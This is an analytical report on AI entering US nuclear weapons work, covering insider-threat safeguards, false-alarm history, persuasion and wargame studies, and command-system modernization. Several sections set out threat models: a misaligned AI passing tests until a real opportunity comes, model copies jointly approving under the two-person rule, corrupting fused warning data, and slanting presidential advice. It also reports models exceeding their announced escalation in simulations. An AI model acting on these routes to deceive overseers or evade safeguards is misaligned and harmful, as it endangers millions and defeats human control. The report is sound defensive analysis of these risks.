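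Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, gave the most detailed official account of such work in War on the Rocks' *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, published in September 2026. He described the design of Aires Tide, a vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon meets in flight. A company team had spent most of a year installing a commercial AI model on the Venado supercomputer. Engineers gave the model their specifications and got back thousands of possible designs. Simulations on a second supercomputer narrowed these down, the engineers and the model refined the remaining ones together, and people made the final choice. Aires Tide is not a weapon, but Williams presented it as a way to build future systems faster.

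AI is also taking on more routine work. An Army officer said in November that an agent his team built with the 101st Airborne Division had cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. In October the deputy secretary ordered a trial of AI tools for classifying and declassifying documents. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that if the trial succeeds, the tools will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions, which hundreds of officials now have the power to make. Adoption is slower in nuclear operations, where Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say it has been a lower priority, although the military is bringing AI into the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems (War on the Rocks, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, 2026).

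The main official limit is that the decision to use nuclear weapons is "reserved for the President alone", as Williams wrote. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy at the White House, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that people sometimes mistake this limit for a ban on AI anywhere in nuclear command. He wants AI used throughout the command system, for example to detect attacks, as long as the president makes the decision. An AI could therefore become an insider in design, maintenance, cyber defense or early warning without breaking the rule.

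### Why insiders are the hard case

Locks and fences keep unauthorized people away from nuclear weapons, but they do much less against people whose jobs require access. A weapon that nobody could reach would be useless, so every nuclear state has to trust some people and limit what they can do with their access.

Peter Feaver's work treats civilian control of the military as a problem of delegation. Political leaders give a task to officers who know more about it than they do, then decide how closely to watch them and how to punish disobedience. An AI is harder to watch because its users often can't follow how it reached a result. The threat of punishment also may not deter it.

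Bunn and Sagan (2014) report in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In 1992, for example, Leonid Smirnov stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant where he had long been a trusted employee.

Bunn and Sagan argue that organizations with carefully selected staff are especially likely to overlook the danger from insiders, because leaders keep praising their employees' loyalty and come to take it for granted. After the Indian government sent forces against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar in 1984, the officer in charge of Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's security strengthened her protection against outside attackers. Other officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter, but she refused because of how it would look politically.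 Two of those bodyguards killed her that October.

Organizations also ignore warning signs when nobody gains by acting on them. Major Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, had defended suicide bombers to colleagues for years before he killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in 2009. Removing him would have been slow and troublesome, and the Army needed psychiatrists. All his formal evaluations were positive.

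Bunn and Sagan warn of a "halo effect", in which managers assume that a well-liked employee is trustworthy. A useful AI could benefit from a similar effect, since staff would probably like a model that saved them weeks of work. Anyone who reported its odd behavior might also deprive colleagues of a tool they relied on.

### What each safeguard assumes

Most safeguards limit insiders by relying on assumptions that hold for people. The table shows how each assumption applies to an AI with legitimate access.

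| Safeguard | Assumption | If the insider is an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | The threat is outside | It does not keep out a model that staff have installed, but it does keep the model away from outside networks |
| Coded lock | Whoever reaches the weapon lacks the code | Holds, unless the AI works on systems that handle codes |
| Need to know | Each person sees a small part of the whole | Weak if the AI can read many offices' data |
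| Two-person rule | Two people judge separately | Fails if one model does both jobs |
| Personnel screening | Past and present conduct reveal character | Mostly fails, so testing has to replace it |
| Physical custody | Guards and locked doors can stop the insider | Holds, because the AI needs a person to act for it |

The need-to-know rule limits staff to the information their own work requires. It works partly because one person can read and remember only so much. Garrett Lee, an executive at the technology company Broadcom, described to MeriTalk a hypothetical AI with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployments, each properly protected. If someone asked it which units would have trouble over the next 60 days, it could produce an assessment of weaknesses that no single document contained. Broadcom sells security products, and Lee's example did not involve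 nuclear units. But NNSA's new cloud connects distant sites, so a model there might combine more information than a human insider could. NNSA says the cloud maintains boundaries between users, but the public can't check how strict they are.

### Do two copies count as two people?

Two copies of one model could give both approvals required under the two-person rule, but they would be poor checks on each other because they had the same training.

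A second reviewer adds less protection when more of the two reviewers' mistakes share a cause. If each reviewer wrongly approves one request in a thousand and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about one request in a million. But some mistakes may come from something that misleads both reviewers, such as the same false document. If *p* is each reviewer's error rate and *c* is the share of errors with a common cause, the chance that both fail is *cp* + ((1 − *c*)*p*)². If a tenth of the errors have a common cause, that chance is about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than if the mistakes were unrelated. If nine-tenths do, it is about one in 1,100, and the second reviewer adds almost no protection.

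A second copy of a model can still catch random slips, because the model may answer the same question differently when it starts over. The second copy would be much less likely to object to a goal that both copies shared. The two might not need to communicate, since each could expect the other to approve.

Pairs of people can fail together too. Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards conspired to kill her. In 2004, thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland by kidnapping the families of the two managers who had to open the vault together. (A court later acquitted one of the managers of taking part.) An AI model can't be coerced through its family, but someone who tampered with its next update could change every copy at once.

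The Pentagon has agreements with eight suppliers, which might make it practical to use another company's model as the second reviewer. A human reviewer would have to understand the AI's work well enough to judge it. NTI observes that the people who build frontier models generally do not understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. Few people may therefore be able to recognize an AI's mistakes in a nuclear job.

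### Can the military screen a model?

Screening methods come from the study of people, and very little of that knowledge applies to software. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, which draws on 35 years of research, stresses human factors and social science over purely technological approaches. Screening is imperfect even for people, as when the CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed lie detector tests while spying for Moscow.

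But testers can put a model, unlike a recruit, in thousands of invented situations and read a record of everything it did. If it does nothing forbidden in 10,000 independent tests, they can be 95 percent confident that its rate of forbidden acts is below about 3 in 10,000. That is a strong result for one officer's career, but a model that acted a million times could still do something forbidden up to about 300 times.

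The calculation also assumes that real use resembles the tests. A model that could recognize a real opportunity to misbehave, and misbehaved only then, would pass any number of tests. Each new version would need its own tests, because its behavior might have changed.

Monitoring a model after it enters service could catch problems that the tests missed. For a review published in October 2026, GAO surveyed one official from each of 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not follow the department's principles for responsible AI. The division that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten authorized positions.

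Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the military has stricter certification rules for nuclear weapon systems. The review is therefore better evidence of how the department supervises AI in general than of how it would supervise AI in those systems.

### Could an AI talk people into helping?

An AI that controlled no machinery would need people to move weapons, turn keys or enter codes. Researchers have measured how well AI persuades people, though in much easier circumstances.

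Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They released the study in June 2026 and later added a follow-up. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person without being told which, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

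| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Everyone except the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the researchers also paid the debaters to prepare. The coaching let debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

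The AI's lead seems to have come mainly from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed opinions more, and participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

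In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Some first talked to an AI and others to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on a new donation decision was too small to detect.

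These results are weak evidence about whether an AI could talk a missile crew into launching. The participants had volunteered for paid surveys and were giving away at most a pound that the researchers had just offered them. A launch officer would be risking prison and an enormous number of deaths, and could not act alone. Crews also decide by checking codes rather than listening to arguments, so an AI's ability to produce many claims quickly would not help. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that their participants were talking to strangers, by text and for low stakes, and that even a very persuasive AI may not be able to reach its targets.

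The study is more relevant to people with ordinary jobs around the weapons, such as programmers, schedulers and reviewers. An AI might only ask them to approve a change that looked routine, so it would not have to persuade them to support a launch. They might also already be used to taking its advice. At Minot in 2007, airmen moved six nuclear warheads without knowing it, because they believed the missiles carried dummies.

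An AI inside an office would also talk to the same people every day. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect. They also mention that a misaligned AI could influence the people who audit it.

### Custody, separate roles and suspicion

The main safeguards have never depended on trusting every insider, which is the best reply to these worries. Guards hold the weapons, different people hold the codes, and the launch crews answer to neither group. Staff who handle weapons must watch each other and report worrying behavior. An AI that deceived one engineer would still have to get past all of these people, just as a disloyal engineer would.

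This reply is strong for launch and detonation. The known models in the weapons laboratories run on computers with no publicly known link to a launch system. A launch would need the help of people who work in different places and for different commanders, so an AI would have to deceive or recruit several of them without any of them raising the alarm. A locked storage site also keeps out a persuasive AI as well as it keeps out a less persuasive one.

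It is weaker for sabotage. A flaw in a design or in maintenance software could get past many people, because later staff may check only that the work meets its specification. With Aires Tide, people made the final choice, but from options that simulations and an AI model had already narrowed. Separate physical tests might still find such a flaw.

The reply also depends on people continuing to fill the separate roles. If copies of one model wrote a maintenance plan, reviewed it and watched the network for intruders, the three roles would still be formally separate, but a single flaw in the model could defeat all of them. Staff might also become less likely to question an AI that is right day after day. No public evidence shows that the military has handed a chain of nuclear tasks to AI in this way.

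Competition with industry may push officials in that direction. Williams said in June 2026 that the government "can no longer set the pace" in AI and has to keep up with companies, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. He also said NNSA could no longer take five to seven years to buy technology. If NNSA adopted new models as fast as companies released them, its staff would have to test each one just as quickly or put it to use before they had finished testing it.

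## Could an AI bring about an authorized launch by deceiving the people in charge?

In principle it could, because use control stops only unauthorized acts. A strike ordered by a deceived president would be lawful, so the locks would not prevent it, and the AI would not need to steal codes or deceive missile crews.

An officer's duty to refuse an unlawful order would probably not help either. A strike in response to an apparent nuclear attack is the easiest kind to justify, and the officers would see the same false information as the president. Since the president has sole authority to order a launch, protection against this deception depends on how hard it is to mislead one person and a few advisers.

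### The false alarms

Warning systems have reported nuclear attacks that weren't happening several times, without anybody trying to deceive anyone. These are the best-known cases.

| Date | False input | What stopped it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | American computers treated a missile attack drill as real | Satellite data showed no missiles | Six minutes |
| 3 and 6 June 1980 | A faulty computer chip generated reports of Soviet missiles | Officers found no other sign of an attack | Minutes; accounts differ |
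| 26 September 1983 | Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm | About five minutes, by later accounts |
| 25 January 1995 | Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket | Officers saw that it was not heading for Russia | Reportedly about eight minutes |

The 1979 alarm began at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the headquarters in Colorado that watches for missile and air attacks. The news agency UPI (2019) reported that NORAD's screens indicated the Soviet Union had fired hundreds of missiles. The warning also appeared at three other command centers, so it did not look like a local fault. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the pattern matched an all-out attack on American command centers, bombers and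 missiles.

Missile crews went on heightened alert, bomber crews ran to their aircraft, and at least ten fighters took off, as did the airborne command post, without the president on board. Six minutes after the warning, the satellites had still not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided against retaliation, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. But officials said at the time that staff had been skeptical of the alert and had not thought it urgent enough to notify top officials, according to a press report reproduced as NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979).

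Three more malfunctions set off the American warning system within months, according to Kimball (2019). In the most famous story, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a 3 a.m. telephone call reporting that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. He was about to call Carter when he learned that the alarm was false. Kimball dates the call to 3 June 1980. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* attributes the alarm to routine testing of an overworked computer system, which fits the 1979 incident better. Contemporary notes by a general on Brzezinski's staff suggest that Brzezinski may have confused two alarms.

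On 6 June the computers produced almost the same false information again. Officers had seen the same fault three days earlier, and this time they responded at a lower level of alert. The airborne command post stayed on the ground, though some bomber crews started their engines (White House, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack*, 1980). Repeated false alarms make staff harder to fool, but also slower to believe a real warning.

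Petrov later said he doubted the alarm partly because it showed only five missiles, when he expected an American first strike to involve hundreds. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) credits a doubting duty officer with single-handedly stopping a Soviet launch. This probably overstates the officer's role, since Soviet procedure still required a preliminary command from the leaders and, normally, evidence of nuclear explosions.

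In 1995, a Russian radar that was working properly detected a Norwegian rocket launched to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice never reached the radar crews. The rocket's path looked like that of a missile from an American submarine, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin and his nuclear briefcase. Specialists disagree about how dangerous the incident was.

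Most of these false inputs had flaws that gave them away, such as the warning of only five missiles that Petrov received. The 1979 drill was more convincing because its designers meant it to look like a full Soviet attack. An AI trying to deceive a warning center would also design its false attack to look real.

### Why satellites and radars must agree

Dual phenomenology is the practice of confirming a warning with two kinds of sensor. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines soon after launch. Ground radars detect the missile or its warheads several minutes later, once they rise above the horizon. Sunlight on clouds may set off a heat sensor, but it doesn't produce a radar echo.

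A second kind of sensor can make a warning much more reliable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that on an ordinary day the chance of an attack in any given hour is one in a million, and that satellites and radars each give a convincing false alarm in one hour out of 10,000. If the satellites report an attack, the chance that it is real is only about 1 percent, because false alarms are a hundred times more common than attacks. If the radars also report it, and their errors are unrelated to the satellites' errors, the chance rises to about 99 percent.

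The same satellite report would be more credible in a crisis. If the chance of an attack in a given hour had risen to one in a thousand, a warning from the satellites alone would have about a 91 percent chance of being correct. An AI that persuaded leaders that war was likely would therefore make any later false alarm more believable, without tampering with any sensors.

The check also depends on the two reports reaching people separately. In 1979 the false data came from the computers, not the satellites, and went to four command centers at once. Officers caught the error because they could compare the warning with what the satellites were detecting. As with Perimeter, an intruder who controlled the computers that combine the data might make the two sensors appear to agree. Officers could still catch the deception if they could contact the satellite and radar stations directly in time.

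### Launch under attack

The time pressure comes largely from an option called launch under attack, roughly the American version of launch on warning. It is meant to get the land-based missiles off the ground before an enemy, which knows where the silos are, could destroy them. Detecting an attack, assessing the warning, reaching the president and sending the order would use up most of a Russian missile's half-hour flight, leaving the president only a few minutes to decide.

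AI Frontiers estimates that leaders have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and weigh a response. It warns that hypersonic weapons, which maneuver around sensors and defenses, could cut this to less than ten minutes. People also make worse decisions under such pressure. Leaders tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. Some of the most dangerous options in the Cuban missile crisis came up in its first days, but Kennedy's advisers had time to discard them.

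The Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy said that the United States kept the ability to launch during a nuclear attack but did not rely on it, so the president could also wait. If an AI faked a missile attack, waiting half an hour would defeat the deception however many sensors the AI had corrupted, because no missiles would arrive. A firm policy of waiting would protect against a faked attack better than any code, but it would risk losing the missile silos if the attack were real.

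### What an AI would need

An AI with network access might try to corrupt the warning data. It would have to fake an attack that both kinds of sensor seemed to confirm, keep the data consistent across several command centers, and prevent people from discovering the truth by telephone, all within minutes and without a rehearsal. Faking one report from one sensor might be much easier, but officers would probably distrust it outside a crisis.

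Leaders could form a false picture of an adversary even if the warning system played no part, as Soviet leaders did in 1983. A secret American review, declassified in 2015, concluded that they had believed the United States was seeking enough superiority to launch a nuclear first strike. Two months after Petrov's false alarm, a war scare put Soviet strategic nuclear forces on alert. According to the review, the United States might have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger".

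AI makes it easier to create such false impressions. According to *AI Frontiers*, American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and shared them online. The Chinese military has practiced using AI in exercises to distort what an enemy's AI perceives. Intelligence agencies can compare sources, and governments can call each other, but they have no equivalent of the satellite-and-radar check for a claim about what a foreign leader intends. Such a claim can also remain believable for longer than a false missile warning, which is disproved when no missiles land within thirty minutes.

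To slant the advice the president gets, an AI would need insider-level access, or at least to be in use in the office of somebody who briefs the president. It wouldn't have to lie, because it could leave out a reassuring report or list three military responses and no diplomatic one. It could also describe a doubtful report as reliable. Rendall and colleagues worry that leaders may rely too heavily on an AI in a crisis even if it isn't trying to deceive them. Leaders may forget that an AI can miss things people grasp by intuition and that adversaries can manipulate it.

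### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

Several research teams have tested what AI models choose or recommend in such crises. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each governed a fictional country for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade negotiations to nuclear strikes. The researchers ran each combination of model and starting scenario ten times.

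Nuclear strikes made up at most 0.21 percent of the actions of the four models with safety training, and two of those models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, chose none. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without that training, chose them about 7 percent of the time. Rivera and colleagues also saw sudden jumps in aggression that they could not predict.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in a longer contest. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modeled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose one, which could differ from the one announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

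In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller weapons for use in the theater of war. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. The table shows the percentage of each model's games in which it reached each level of escalation.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
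| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

*AI Frontiers* summarized the study by saying that models reached for the nuclear trigger 95 percent of the time, but that is the share of games, not of decisions. The figure may also overstate actual use, because Payne seems to count any game that reached the level of nuclear use or a higher one, and some of the higher options are threats. All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme move, which a rule simulating accidents raised to the maximum.

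Two other results are harder to dismiss. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A president deciding whether to launch under attack would also face a deadline.

A larger study found much less support for using nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to choose among five options in 76 crisis scenarios, from no escalation to nuclear use. It also tested three other areas of nuclear policy, collecting about 380,000 answers in all. No model recommended nuclear use in 2 percent or more of its crisis answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model.

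The two studies don't contradict each other, because Payne's models were trying to beat an opponent over many turns, while Jensen and colleagues asked theirs for a single recommendation. Neither study compared its models with human experts, so neither shows whether AI is more aggressive than the people it might advise.

The benchmark's more worrying finding for a president's staff is that the models' advice was inconsistent. The researchers asked each model every question five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers matched on only 43 percent of the crisis questions. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models also chose nuclear threats or use more often when advising North Korea (31 percent) than the United States (10 percent). Some of that difference may reflect the two countries' real policies.

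*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that even the language of the question can affect whether a model chooses a nuclear strike. Touchent asked nine models to choose a move in a board game where a nuclear strike guaranteed victory and the victim could not retaliate. When the two sides were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of English runs and 17 percent of Japanese ones. Five other models launched in most or all of their runs in every language. The game was much simpler than a real crisis, and Touchent used a game partly because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use.

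If well-behaved models give different answers to the same question, a misaligned AI's deliberately slanted recommendation will not stand out. Officials could more easily notice a consistent slant by asking several times, in different words and with different models, but they may not have time to do this in a crisis.

### Would officials follow the advice?

An AI's advice matters only if people act on it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile, with seven to ten seconds for each. The cadets then received possibly wrong advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task three years earlier.

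The cadets changed their answers in 6.5 percent of cases, about half as often as the public (11.6 percent). They were nearly twice as likely to change an answer when told that their adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested. This is sensible, and Kahn and colleagues see it as a sign that military education helps. But a misaligned AI might do very well in testing, and the same habit would then lead officers to trust it. The cadets were also looking at aircraft and could often check the answer for themselves.

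A workshop held by the European Leadership Network, a security policy research group, dealt more directly with nuclear decisions. Participants, including military advisers, behavioral scientists and technology developers, worked through a simulated nuclear crisis with uncertain information and AI-generated advice. In *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, Pogrebna and Paul (2026) identify seven biases that matter in such crises, including overconfidence, worst-case thinking and the assumption that an enemy always acts in bad faith.

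The AI sometimes reinforced these biases and sometimes exposed them. Participants tended to trust it when it confirmed what they already believed and dismiss it when it didn't. Confident speakers often influenced the outcome more than the data did. The workshop was a structured discussion rather than a controlled experiment, so it can't show how large these effects are. It suggests that a deceptive AI would have little success telling a calm president to attack, but might do much better with a president who already feared the worst.

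Persuasion also takes time. In the experiments on AI persuasion described earlier, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A president deciding whether to launch under attack would have less time than that, so an AI trying to shape the president's beliefs would have to start before the crisis.

### What the games cannot show about intent

None of these simulations tested a misaligned AI. The models were trying to win a game or recommend an action, as the researchers had asked. If a model pushes openly for nuclear strikes, its users can see the problem and stop using it. An AI with a hidden slant could pass these tests, as it could pass screening, by recommending restraint until a real crisis. How often a model recommends nuclear strikes in these tests is therefore weak evidence of whether it is safe or has hostile goals.

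Payne's games provide some evidence about the ability to deceive. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time when the stakes were low, but at higher levels of escalation it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 percent of cases. However, the game allowed bluffing, and Claude was bluffing an opponent, not the people running the simulation. The same skill might be useful against a human leader, but none of the simulations included one.

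### Is human misjudgment the larger danger?

An *AI Frontiers* commentary argues that the threat of AI starting a nuclear war distracts from the more realistic threat that AI will make people more likely to start one. It considers countries unlikely to let AI decide on a launch, because leaders are reluctant to give up the decision, the public would probably object, and an enemy might manipulate the system's inputs. A study of more than 9,000 AI projects for which the Chinese military requested proposals found none concerned with nuclear decisions. The commentary warns that AI could instead speed up an arms race, confuse leaders and shorten the time they have to think.

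The history of false alarms supports much of this. Faulty equipment and human mistakes caused all of them, and no AI was involved. People can also disregard correct information from a machine. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner although, by Kahn and colleagues' account, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that every nuclear state will refuse to delegate. Still, the argument that states will refuse is persuasive for those whose leaders have the most to lose by giving up control.

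The argument does not cover deception, because a leader who has delegated nothing can still make the wrong decision for reasons an AI supplied. *AI Frontiers* says that leaders would not blindly follow an AI's advice against their own judgment. But a deceptive AI would try to influence that judgment, and the workshop suggests it would do best by agreeing with the leader. The dangers of human misjudgment and AI deception therefore overlap, and giving people more time and independent information reduces both.

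Petrov had reason to doubt the warning because he knew that the satellite system was new and because he had his own idea of what an American attack would look like. An officer who knew the sensors only through an AI's summary would have fewer grounds for doubt.

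## How could AI-enabled modernization weaken the safeguards?

The United States is replacing or rebuilding most of its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system, which consists of the people, sensors, computers and links that warn of an attack and carry orders to the forces. Many of the current parts are analog, and replacing them with digital ones will make it much easier for engineers to connect and update the parts and add AI to them. Intruders will gain some of the same opportunities. Gebara (2026), testifying for the Air Force in April, described a "comprehensive recapitalization" that covers the missiles and aircraft as well as the command system.

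### From floppy disks to new satellites

The best-known outdated system is the Strategic Automated Command and Control System, which carries emergency action messages to the nuclear forces. GAO reported in 2016 that it ran on a 1970s IBM computer and stored data on eight-inch floppy disks. The Air Force replaced the disks with solid-state storage in 2019.

Old equipment like the disks gets some protection from its age. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a report for the Federation of American Scientists, notes that analog and early computer designs avoid some modern kinds of cyberattack. He sees growing danger where engineers connect them to new digital parts, since an attacker might insert malicious code or false signals at those connections. The table lists the main replacements apart from the land-based missiles, drawing on Hays and, for the Navy's aircraft, on the Congressional Research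 Service.

| Part | Present equipment | Replacement | Schedule and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile-warning satellites | A few large infrared satellites, mostly in high orbit | New large satellites, plus many smaller ones in several orbits | Under way |
| Satellites that carry launch orders | Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) | Evolved Strategic Satcom | 2030s; $2.8 billion for the first two satellites |
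| Warning radars | Cold War sites | Upgrades to the same sites | Continuing |
| Flying command post for national leaders | E-4B | A new aircraft | $13 billion contract from 2024 |
| Aircraft that relay orders to submarines | E-6B | E-130J | E-6B stays until fiscal 2038; $1.2 billion requested for fiscal 2026 |

The E-6B also serves as the airborne post that can take control of the land-based missiles if their underground centers fail. Its successor will only relay orders to submarines, and in 2025 Strategic Command was still studying how to replace the missile-control role. Congress has since limited some Air Force funds until the service submits a plan for buying a new airborne command post, according to the Congressional Research Service. Putting the two jobs on separate aircraft would keep one fault from grounding both. Until the Air Force chooses a replacement, however, the future of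 this important backup is uncertain.

### Sentinel and its launch centers

Sentinel will replace the Minuteman launch control system as well as the missile. GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026) reports an Air Force cost estimate of at least $141 billion and describes the actual cost as uncertain. Rising costs passed a legal limit in January 2024, and the Pentagon withdrew its approval for full development. In September 2026 General Dale White, who oversees the program, said he was on track to regain approval, which the Air Force expected by the end of the year. But on cost he said, "I don't think we're anywhere near a number right now," according to Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (2026).

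In February, GAO put Sentinel's first flight in March 2028, about four years late. By September, the Air Force planned to launch a test missile from a pad in California in June 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Design for Ground Support of Sentinel 'Has Really Turned the Corner'*. It still expects the first operational missiles in the early 2030s. GAO warned that the Air Force may have to keep Minuteman III until 2050, 14 years longer than planned, so crews may work with two very different launch systems for many years.

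The Air Force first planned to reuse the old silos and most of the old cable routes, but in October it announced that it could not. According to The Vanguard USA's *Sentinel ICBM review reopens as Air Force turns to new silos*, the Air Force now proposes to build up to 30 new silos at the Wyoming base and up to 60 at the bases in Montana and North Dakota. It would also build launch centers on the sites of the old ones and lay fiber-optic cable along new routes. The final environmental review should appear in spring 2028.

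Northrop Grumman, the main contractor for the Sentinel ICBM, describes a system of 450 silos, 24 launch centers and about 8,000 kilometers of fiber, as reported in Interfax's *ВВС США утвердило намеченное на 2027 год первое летное испытание МБР Sentinel*. The planned underground network would cost $2 billion, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Plans $2 Billion Underground Network for New LGM-35A Sentinel ICBM* (2026).

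Minuteman has 45 launch centers for 450 silos, or one for every ten. If Sentinel has 24, each would cover about 19. If the Air Force keeps one crew in each center, about half as many officers would be on watch to notice a wrongful launch command and cancel it. The public plans don't show whether Sentinel will keep the rule that two crews must vote for a launch, or the delay that lets other crews cancel one. Better monitoring might make up for having fewer crews, but the safeguard would then depend more on the monitoring software.

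That software is behind schedule. GAO found that the Air Force and the contractor had not finalized its design or the measures for tracking its development. The delay gives the Air Force a chance to correct early mistakes, GAO notes, but it also puts pressure on the people who test the software. Northrop Grumman says the system's open architecture will let the Air Force add new technology throughout a service life of about fifty years. Hays thinks that the modernized command systems may still be operating when AI exceeds human abilities, and that present designs are "wholly unprepared" for it.

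### Links to the conventional forces

The Pentagon is also building Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) to connect sensors, weapons and headquarters across all the armed forces and use AI to combine their data. CJADC2 is meant for conventional war, but Hays argues that its tools for detecting threats and sharing information are directly relevant to nuclear command, and that the two have to fit together.

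Nuclear and conventional forces already share some equipment, which specialists call entanglement. AEHF satellites are certified to carry nuclear orders but mostly carry conventional messages. An enemy might attack such a satellite to win a conventional battle, and American leaders might mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear war.

Data sharing between conventional and nuclear military networks could make the nuclear ones easier for an AI to reach. A model that the Pentagon had put on a conventional network would have insider-level access there. If that network exchanged data with the nuclear system, the model would already be on a connected network, and software that enforces rules about which messages may pass would have replaced the air gap. No public source shows that CJADC2 has such a connection to the systems that carry launch orders.

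Entanglement could also make war more likely without any intrusion. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, imagines an AI with authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If the AI did as its operators asked and attacked satellites that also served the other side's nuclear forces, that side might believe its deterrent was under attack.

Many of the smaller satellites now going into orbit may contribute to nuclear warning without being certified for nuclear command. The military's formal certification process is meant to ensure that equipment will do exactly what its designers intended, even under attack. Today's main warning satellites have passed it, but Hays writes that deployment of the smaller ones is outpacing answers to questions about how to certify them.

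A larger number of satellites is harder to destroy, and also harder to deceive if each reports separately. An AI trying to fake an attack might find an uncertified satellite easier to corrupt than a certified one, but it would have to corrupt many of them. The software that combines the reports would be a better target, as it is with today's sensors.

### Where the military uses AI, and where it doesn't

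General Anthony Cotton, who then led Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He saw opportunities to bring AI into the nuclear systems architecture and promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision on nuclear use. Hays found no explicit American policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command. He attributes this to prudence and "persistent strategic ambivalence".

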